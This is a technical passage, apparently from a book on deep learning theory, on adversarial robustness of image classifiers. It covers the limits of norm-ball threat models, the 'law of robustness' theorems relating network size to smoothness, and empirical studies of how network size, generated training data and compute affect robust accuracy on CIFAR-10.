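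A norm ball leaves out many changes that people ignore when recognising a picture. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values by large amounts, which puts the result far outside the usual balls. Robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness to such changes.

A ball can also include changes to what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a goldfinch photograph in which a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps the label "goldfinch" throughout a ball of that radius mislabels the pineapple.

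Tramèr and colleagues measured how often this happens by altering MNIST digits within an $\ell_\infty$ ball to change which digit people saw. Their program found a similar training image of another digit, aligned it with the original using small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. They also altered some digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

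| Method and radius | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| Program, radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, radius 0.4 | 88% |

The radius of 0.3 is less than half the MNIST separation of 0.737, so a classifier can exist that withstands perturbations of that size on every training image. But separation measures only the distance between images in the data set, and people also recognise digits outside it.

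Even a proof of robustness can then be misleading. One network is proven to label at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct under every such perturbation.

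Networks can learn this excessive stability because it still gives correct answers on the test set. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even under large $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, although people do not define an 8 that way. Among the roughly twenty images that the program had successfully changed at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought networks closer to people's judgements, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

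A better distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. With such a distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one labelled picture per class to classify every picture correctly.

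Norm balls are useful because they set a precise requirement that researchers can test. One misclassified point inside the ball shows that a classifier fails the requirement, and a proof can sometimes rule out all such points. The broader definition counts any input designed to cause a wrong answer, so it requires a true label for every possible input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the ball as a model of the attacker and not as a complete account of what looks similar.

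If the radius is small enough that no perturbation changes the true label, robustness inside the ball is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails there is wrong by any standard. Only human judgement can confirm that a radius is small enough, and the results of Bartoldson and colleagues cast doubt on whether even 8/255 is small enough for CIFAR-10. This argument supports using the ball as a test more than as the sole aim of training. On MNIST, even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to miss a change that turned one digit into another.

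## Does a larger network allow a smoother fit?

A smoother fit guarantees a larger margin around the training points. If a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ outputs the correct label, 1 or −1, at each training point, the margin is at least $1/L$. A group of theorems known as the law of robustness gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any network of a given size that fits its training data.

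The earlier bounds on network size for robust fitting describe the hardest data sets, while the law of robustness covers almost all random data sets of certain kinds. It also has a stricter requirement: the network must be smooth everywhere, not just correct inside the balls. Distances below are $\ell_2$ unless stated otherwise.

### A conjecture about two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, first proposed the law. In their model, the $N$ inputs are random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and coin tosses determine the labels, +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with $m$ hidden units that fits all the labels has

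$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\sqrt{\frac Nm}$$

for some constant $c$. The weights may have any size, and the activation (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum) may be any Lipschitz function.

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie at least 1 apart, so some smooth function fits the labels, but a small network may be unable to represent it. Fitting $N$ examples with $d$ values each, without regard to smoothness, takes about $N/d$ units, which is 16 for 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each. For a network that small, the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt d$, or about 55. Reducing the constant to a fixed number would take on the order of $N$ units.

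With $N$ units, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N 10\,y_i\max(0,\;x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

Each unit responds only in a small cap of the sphere around its own training point. Its output, before multiplication by the label, rises from 0 at the edge of the cap to 1 at the centre. The caps do not overlap, so the Lipschitz constant on the sphere is at most 10. The network's output is zero outside the caps, and a new random point almost never falls inside one. Like the bump network, this network fits its training data robustly but is useless on new data.

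At the other extreme, a single linear unit can fit the labels if $N$ is below a fixed fraction of $d$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{2N}$, which matches the conjectured order for $m=1$. For sizes in between, Bubeck and colleagues assigned each unit a group of $N/m$ examples with the same label, which gives a Lipschitz constant of order $N\log d/m$, larger than $\sqrt{N/m}$. They conjectured that a suitable activation can achieve $\sqrt{N/m}$ over the whole range. They proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as when $N$ is about as large as $d$.

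### A theorem for any model with $p$ parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and many other models. Here $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in $N$ and $d$.
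- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of them are nearly constant. For every bounded function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,
$$\Pr\big(|g(x)-\mathbb E\,g|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$
- The labels contain noise. Their variance for a given input, averaged over all inputs, is a positive number $\sigma^2$.

With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ then has

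$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}\right).$$

A two-layer network with $m$ units has about $md$ parameters, so the bound is again of order $\sqrt{N/m}$. This bound does not settle the conjecture, because the conjecture allows weights of any size.

The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the squared error of the best possible predictor. It equals 1 for coin-toss labels and 0.19 if 5% of otherwise predictable labels are flipped at random. A network with a training error well below $\sigma^2$ has therefore fitted some of the noise. The law would fail without noise, because a small network might represent a smooth true rule exactly.

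The proof first considers a single function chosen before seeing the data. On a sphere in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 typically differs from its average by about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018. To fit coin-toss labels, it must equal 1 at about half the training points and −1 at the others. At least one of these values is at least 1 away from the function's average, or about 55 times the typical deviation. The chance that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $N$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$, leaving out constants in the exponent.

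The second step counts the functions that training can choose from. Rounding each parameter to one of $G$ values leaves $G^p$ functions, and the first assumption ensures that rounding barely changes any of them. The chance that at least one fits the labels is at most

$$G^p\,e^{-Nd/L^2}=\exp\left(p\ln G-\frac{Nd}{L^2}\right).$$

This is negligible unless $p\ln G$ is about as large as $Nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{Nd/(p\ln G)}$. For random data of CIFAR-10's size, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower bound on $L$ is 55 for 50,000 parameters, 10 for 1.5 million and 1 for 154 million.

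The order of the bound is the best possible for models in general. A function built from one smooth bump per example fits the data with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $N$ or $d$, and storing the examples and labels takes $N(d+1)$ numbers. Projecting the inputs into fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the function steeper, at the rate the theorem gives. Bubeck and Sellke show that compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound, since the large network's size can improve the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor.

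### What the formula gives for image collections

Applying the formula to images requires a value for $d$. The number of pixel values would be too high if images lie near a low-dimensional surface, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension, which they take to be between 15 and 150 for MNIST. With 60,000 images, a smooth fit would then need about one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks became robust on MNIST with between 200,000 and three million parameters. The two ranges overlap only between about one and three million, but the prediction is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

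For ImageNet, they counted 14 million images and assumed an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published dimension estimate of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters, within the size range of networks that already existed. They note that a surface confined to a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low. They call the whole comparison highly speculative and list further gaps between theory and experiment. Nobody knows the noise level of these datasets, and the experiments used $\ell_\infty$ attacks and measured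 accuracy on attacked test images, which the theorem does not cover.

### Other data and other measures of smoothness

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a unit ball, in any norm. Smooth functions may then vary much more from one input to another, and the bound loses its factor of $\sqrt d$:

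$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\Omega\left(\epsilon\sqrt{\frac Np}\right).$$

For 50,000 examples, this bound is at most of order 1 once a network has 50,000 parameters, so it places almost no restriction on modern image networks. That doesn't show that 50,000 parameters are enough for a smooth fit, because the stronger law still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry. The bound is also weaker than the original conjecture by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because the conjecture counts hidden units and a two-layer network has about $d$ parameters per unit. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a proof of the conjecture for weights of polynomial size.

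They also prove that a model of any size must have steepness of at least order $N^{1/d}$. With enough examples in a bounded space, two with conflicting noisy labels must lie close together, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. With 50,000 examples, $N^{1/d}$ is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.1 in 15, so this effect matters only for very large samples or very low dimensions.

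Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, derive a law from the networks' Rademacher complexity. If $A$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm of a two-layer network's output weights and $B$ the length of each unit's weight vector, they obtain

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{c}{AB}\sqrt{\frac Nm}.$$

This bound has the conjectured form as long as $A$ and $B$ stay fixed. But in the cap construction $A$ is $10\sqrt N$, which makes the bound useless. The $\ell_\infty$ version for deeper networks is weaker than the $\ell_2$ version by only a factor of $\sqrt{\log(2d)}$.

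The original theorem uses squared error and a single numerical output, whereas most classifiers have one output per class and are trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to several outputs and to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

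The Lipschitz constant itself can mislead for classifiers. Dividing every class score by 100 divides the Lipschitz constant by 100, but it changes no label and no margin. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier from a finite class can have a training error clearly below the best achievable test error only if this average distance is at most of order

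$$\frac1\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{Nd}},$$

where $p\ge N$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class and $d$ is large. A large average distance therefore again takes on the order of $Nd$ parameters.

A classifier can have a large average distance to the boundary without giving useful answers on new data. The signed distance to the boundary is a smooth function of the input, so under isoperimetry it varies by only about $1/\sqrt d$. If its average size is much larger than that, nearly all inputs lie on the same side of the boundary, and the classifier gives almost every new input the same label, as the default-label classifier does. This restriction disappears when the data form several well-separated clouds, and the framework extends to that case too.

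### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the original conjecture in July 2026 for ReLU networks and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or normally distributed. With high probability, every ReLU network with $m$ hidden units and a training error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ has

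$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{N}{(m+1)\ln\big(C(m+1)Nd/\epsilon\big)}}.$$

Earlier proofs counted functions by rounding their parameters, which fails when the parameters can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo shows that any smooth two-layer ReLU network with large weights computes the same function as one with moderate weights.

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of the hyperplane where its weighted sum is zero, and it has a kink at the hyperplane, where its slope changes abruptly. Two units with the same hyperplane can have huge weights that cancel, but we can merge them into one unit without changing the function. After merging, we scale every unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1, and call its output weight $\alpha$.

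Now choose a point on one unit's hyperplane that lies on no other unit's hyperplane. Near this point all the other units are linear. Along a path that crosses the hyperplane at a right angle, the network's slope changes from some value $\beta$ to $\beta+\alpha$. A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot have a slope outside the range from $-L$ to $L$, so

$$|\alpha|\le2L.$$

This is the rigidity step: kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. The function

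$$1000\max(0,x)-1000\max(0,x-0.001)$$

shows what happens when two kinks nearly coincide. It is 0 up to $x=0$ and 1 from $x=0.001$ onwards, so the large weights cancel almost everywhere. But between the two kinks the slope is 1,000.

A similar bound holds on the sphere. Bounding the weights leaves few enough distinct functions for the same counting argument to work. The count depends on the number of different kink hyperplanes, so adding redundant units does not weaken the bound. The argument fails on a circle because each unit's kink is only two points, where the kinks of other units can cancel it.

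### Why a third layer escapes the law

Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law with a single adjustable parameter. The signs of the coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ regions, which can be labelled +1 or −1 in $2^{2^d}$ ways. For each labelling, the network contains a fixed function with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$ that matches the labelling except near the boundaries between regions. The adjustable parameter, which can be as large as $2^{2^d}$, selects one of these functions.

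If there are at most $2^d/100$ random training points, with high probability at least three quarters of them lie away from the boundaries and are each the only training point in their region. Some value of the parameter labels all of these points correctly. For $d=100$ and the largest permitted sample, the formula $\sqrt{Nd/p}$ with $p=1$ gives about $10^{15}$, whereas $d^{3/2}$ is 1,000.

The construction needs a specially designed activation function with no known explicit formula. It shows that a law for all three-layer networks must limit the size of the weights, but it leaves open whether a law for three-layer ReLU networks needs the same limit.

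Questions also remain for two-layer networks. Shmalo removes the logarithm for networks with a single hidden unit and any Lipschitz activation, but nobody has shown whether the logarithm is necessary for wider networks. The rigidity step also fails for smooth activations, because two units with nearly equal biases and very large opposite weights can add up to a smooth function.

It is also unknown whether two-layer networks much narrower than $N$ can reach the lower bound. A ReLU network with $2N$ units can fit widely spaced training points with a Lipschitz constant below 5. In a small experiment, Shmalo trained narrower and wider networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth fits:

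| Hidden units $m$ | Measured Lipschitz constant | $\sqrt{N/m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

Increasing the number of units sixteenfold lowered the measured constant by only 14%, while the formula's value fell by 75%. Smoother fits may exist that the training method did not find.

### Size alone does not make a fit smooth

Some models remain steep at any size. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. Training adjusts only the output weights and selects the smallest ones that fit the data. The researchers measure the sensitivity at a new input $z$, defined as

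$$\|z\|_2\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|_2.$$

This sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves by a given fraction of its length. For a broad class of activations and data of high enough dimension, they prove that the sensitivity is at least of order $N^{1/6}$, however many units the model has. The sensitivity therefore grows with the sample size even when the model has far more than $Nd$ parameters.

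Bombari and colleagues also study the neural tangent kernel for two-layer networks of finite width. If the activation gives the same output for $u$ and $-u$, this model's sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{Nd/p}$, which matches the lower bound, so a large enough model is robust in this sense. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in smoothness, depending on what training adjusts and which activation they use.

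Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, reaches a similar conclusion using the root-mean-square size of the gradient instead of the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant can be large only because the function is very steep in a tiny region that inputs almost never enter, and it is then a poor measure of robustness in practice. When $d$ exceeds $N$, infinitely wide random-feature and tangent-kernel models that fit noisy labels still have a root-mean-square gradient of at least order $\sqrt N$ for several activations, including ReLU, so they are no smoother than the linear fit with a single unit.

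These results depend on restricting the class of models. Bubeck and Sellke note that, without restrictions, a function can fit every label while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so no such law can hold for average steepness in all models.

Adding layers can even make a network less smooth. A linear network whose weight matrices all preserve length has Lipschitz constant 1 at any depth. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) study the effect of adding batch normalisation, which rescales each feature so that its values across a batch of inputs have a fixed overall size. They prove that, for every depth, some length-preserving matrices give the normalised network a Lipschitz constant that is exponentially large in the number of layers.

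The proof compares two almost identical batches. A combination of features is absent from the first batch and present but very weak in the second. Repeated normalisation amplifies it in the second batch until it is as strong as the other features, while the first batch still lacks it. Multiplying the layers' separate Lipschitz bounds without accounting for normalisation would miss this growth.

The theorem concerns specially chosen weights and changes to a whole batch. Deployed networks normally apply scaling factors stored during training, so the result does not show that an attack on a single image grows in the same way. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that introduced new directions into an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the noise was random, not adversarial.

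### A smooth fit can still leave a large gap

The law relates a network's size to its smoothness and its training error, and it contains no robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between these quantities as an open problem. More and colleagues establish part of it for squared loss. Let $\widehat R_0$ be the ordinary training loss, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and $r$ the attack radius. If labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1, the robust generalisation gap, measured in squared loss, is at least

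$$\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\widehat R_0}+Lr\Big)^2.$$

The proof takes two steps. An attack can change the output at a training point by at most $Lr$, so the robust training loss is at most the squared term. No predictor can have an expected test loss below the noise level $\sigma^2$, even without an attack.

For coin-toss labels, zero training loss, $L=5$ and $r=0.1$, the gap is at least $1-0.5^2=0.75$. The bound rises to 0.99 at $L=1$ and falls to zero at $L=10$. A smoother fit has a larger guaranteed gap because its robust training loss is lower, while the noise keeps the test loss at 1 or above. The larger gap therefore does not mean that smoothness makes the test loss worse.

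By the law, reaching $L=5$ on random data of CIFAR-10's size takes at least about six million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network of that size may be able to fit the coin-toss labels smoothly, but by the lemma, its low robust training loss would be no evidence of how it performs on new examples.

The lemma is much weaker when there is little label noise. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is 0.19, and the formula does not guarantee a gap at $L=5$ and $r=0.1$. The lemma therefore cannot explain the large gaps that also occur on data with clean labels.

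A smooth fit needs $Nd$ parameters only when training pushes the error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping earlier avoids this requirement, and they see support for this in the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues. Rice and colleagues did not measure the noise level, so their experiments cannot show that the best stopping point was the one the theory suggests.

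## Are larger networks more robust in experiments?

Adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, as Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017. On MNIST, their smallest network gave every image the same label after adversarial training, like the small networks in Li and Li's later experiments, while larger versions could fit the perturbed digits. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide:

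| Measure after adversarial training | Original network | Ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary test accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Robust test accuracy | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The wider network almost eliminated the loss on attacked training images, but its robust test accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. Too little capacity had kept the narrower network from fitting the balls around the training images closely, but something else limited robustness on new images.

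A network can be larger because it is deeper, wider or both. Wide ResNets are named for their depth and width, so Wide ResNet 34-10 has 34 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because each layer connects all its input channels to all its output channels. Training compute depends on the network's size, the number of images it processes and the number of attack steps, so a larger network uses more compute when the other two are equal.

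### Size under ordinary training

Without adversarial training, a larger network is barely more robust to norm-bounded attacks than a smaller one. In the comparison by Mądry and colleagues, making the ordinarily trained network ten times as wide raised its robust accuracy from 0.8% to 3.5%. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, includes one ordinarily trained Wide ResNet 28-10 for reference. This network labels 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.0%.

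Larger ordinary networks are more robust to changes that are not optimised to fool them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images with random perturbations, geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. The changes had no size limit and did not use the models' gradients. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate 13.4 points lower, and a tenfold increase in training images with a rate 3.2 points lower.

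These two figures partly reflect the same improvement, because the larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59). The quality of the data mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before they were altered. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were slightly less robust.

In theory, too, width and depth have different effects. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study how much a small change in the input changes an ordinarily trained network's output on average. They prove that extra width makes the network more sensitive when it has few parameters relative to its data, and less sensitive when it has many. The effect of depth depends on how the random starting weights are chosen. When training barely changes the weights, extra depth reduces sensitivity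 under LeCun initialisation and increases it under He initialisation.

He initialisation differs from LeCun initialisation only in scale: its starting weights have twice the variance, to compensate for ReLU units setting roughly half of the signal to zero. LeCun initialisation lacks this compensation, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and a deeper network starts with a smaller output that changes less. This may account for part of the benefit of depth. But, as with the Lipschitz constant, smaller scores need not mean larger margins.

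### Width and depth under adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a wider network more accurate but less stable under attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) examine this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* Suppose a network labels 84 of 100 images correctly, and attacks cause it to mislabel 30 of those 84. Its robust accuracy is then 54%. If a wider network labels 87 correctly but attacks cause it to mislabel 34 of them, its robust accuracy is only 53%.

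Wu, Chen and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in TRADES, where the number $\beta$ sets the weight of stability relative to ordinary accuracy. With the same $\beta$, wider networks had higher ordinary accuracy but changed their answers more often under attack. They attribute the lower stability to larger local Lipschitz constants, and support this with an analysis of very wide networks. They propose increasing $\beta$ along with the width. Researchers often choose $\beta$ on a small network to save time and then reuse it on a large one, which can make extra width look less useful than it is.

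Published results suggest that width alone helps only a little when the training data stay the same. RobustBench lists three methods that were each used to train both Wide ResNet 34-10 and 34-20 on CIFAR-10 without additional images. The wider network has about four times as many weights, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points higher with each method.

Robustness also depends on where a network has its capacity. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied depth and width separately in the three stages of a Wide ResNet. They found that more parameters did not always help, and that reducing the capacity of the last stage could improve robustness. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before, so with equal depth the last stage contains about three quarters of the weights.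 Shrinking it can therefore remove many parameters without reducing the capacity of the earlier stages.

Extra capacity can also reduce robustness in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study regression with a two-layer random-feature model. They let the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units grow in fixed proportions, and derive an exact formula for the robust test error after adversarial training. Beyond some point, adding units can increase this error. The result shows that more parameters do not always help adversarial training, but it does not carry over directly to image networks, which also train their earlier layers.

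### Size with more training images

Larger networks gain more when they also have enough data. Two groups of entries on RobustBench allow a fairly clean comparison, because each group used one training method on networks of several sizes. One method added a million generated images to CIFAR-10, and the other added 100 million. The table gives robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255:

| Network | Parameters | One million generated images | 100 million generated images |
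|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 36 million | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wide ResNet 70-16 | 267 million | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| Wide ResNet 106-16 | about 400 million | 64.6% | not listed |

With 100 million generated images, the largest network had 7.6 points higher robust accuracy than the smallest, but only 1.4 points higher ordinary accuracy. The last two networks have the same width, so the last row isolates the effect of depth. Adding 36 layers raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points, although a million images may have been too few to make use of the extra layers.

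In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found the same interaction between network size and data. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the activation, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million generated images. Without the generated images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on whether the researchers averaged the weights during training. Adding the images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

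### How much does extra compute buy?

Debenedetti and colleagues then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve through the results:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute. They conclude that extra compute helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

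The study's best network reached 60.1%. On this curve, reaching 70.7% would take roughly ten million times more compute, though the rounded exponent makes that figure very uncertain. But another group had already trained a network to 70.7% in 2023. It used the Wide ResNet 70-16 architecture, which was also the largest in the study, and trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with at most 400 in the study. The main difference was that it used 50 million generated images from a better image generator. The curve therefore shows the effect of compute when training uses at most a million generated images, and is little evidence of its effect with more.

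Small training details matter too. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with 63.6% robust accuracy. Using the same architecture, loss and data, they reached only 59.9% and could not find out why despite careful checks. This 3.7-point difference is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to network size.

### A formula for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size and training data together. They carried out 238 training runs, using Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters to fit the formula. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and the networks saw nearly every image only once. The images came from seven versions of the image generators. The researchers measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated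 and real images and would be zero for a perfect generator.

If $p$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID, their formula for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{N^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third remains however large both become, and only better images can reduce it. The loss is the TRADES loss, and a straight line converts it closely into accuracy under a 40-step attack:

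$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx1.26-0.75\,L.$$

For the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65, the two formulas give these predictions:

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 69.5% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 72.1% |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 72.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 75.4% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited, with an FID of zero | 90% |

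Making the network ten times larger therefore adds about 2.6 points, and using ten times more images adds about 3.3. The last three rows lie far outside the range of the experiments. Within that range, the formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that the researchers had not used to fit it.

The formula probably understates how much increasing size helps small networks. Networks with fewer than 100 million parameters had higher losses than it predicts when they trained on more than 10 million good images. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed this to underfitting and left those runs out of the fit, because few researchers train such small networks on so much data. Including the runs changed the fitted numbers only slightly.

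### Dividing a fixed budget

A training run takes about $7822\,pN$ arithmetic operations, where $p$ is the size of the network and $N$ is the number of training images. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training. For a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on fewer images, so experimenters must choose how to divide the budget between $p$ and $N$.

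Minimising the formula for a given product $pN$ shows that the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues give exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.52 for images, so with 100 times more compute, the best network is about 9 times larger and trains on about 11 times more images. A second fitting method favoured larger networks, especially with poor images. For the worst generator, it gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, since more bad images add little.

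These rules implied that the leading network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images with the same compute. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger network reached 70.7%. This differs from the RobustBench comparison, where the set of images was fixed and the larger networks were more robust.

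With a larger budget, they trained a Wide ResNet 94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, mixed with the original CIFAR-10 images. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% ordinary accuracy. The formula also gives 73.7% for a network of this size, but that figure is for accuracy under the 40-step attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

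Further progress along this route would take far more computation. That training run took more than $10^{21}$ operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, even with unlimited perfect data. That many operations would occupy 25,000 modern processors for about 3,000 years.

### Does the plateau come from the attacks?

The formula levels off near 90% even for unlimited networks and perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacks change what a picture shows, as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on MNIST. To test this, they had three members of their team label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The participants had no time limit, and later labelled the unperturbed versions too. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

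The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the formula's limit.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people who judged it gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, one attacked horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%.

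The study supports the claim that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, but it does not show that invalid images cause the whole plateau. People were about 25 points more accurate on the unperturbed versions, but mislabelled roughly a tenth of them. At least three of the 9.5 points they lost may come from pictures that are hard to recognise without any attack. The attacks targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. There were only three human judges, all from the research team.

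The test images also depend on the network, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool one particular classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so attacks on a more robust network might produce more invalid images. But removing images only from the network's own errors can raise its score and never lower it.

### Separating the effects of size, data and training time

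Results for Wide ResNet 70-16 show how much can change while the number of parameters stays at 267 million. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, list four published versions:

| Generated images | Length of training | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 epochs | 63.7% |
| 1 million | 800 epochs | 64.2% |
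| 100 million | 2,000 epochs | 66.1% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 2,000 epochs | 70.7% |

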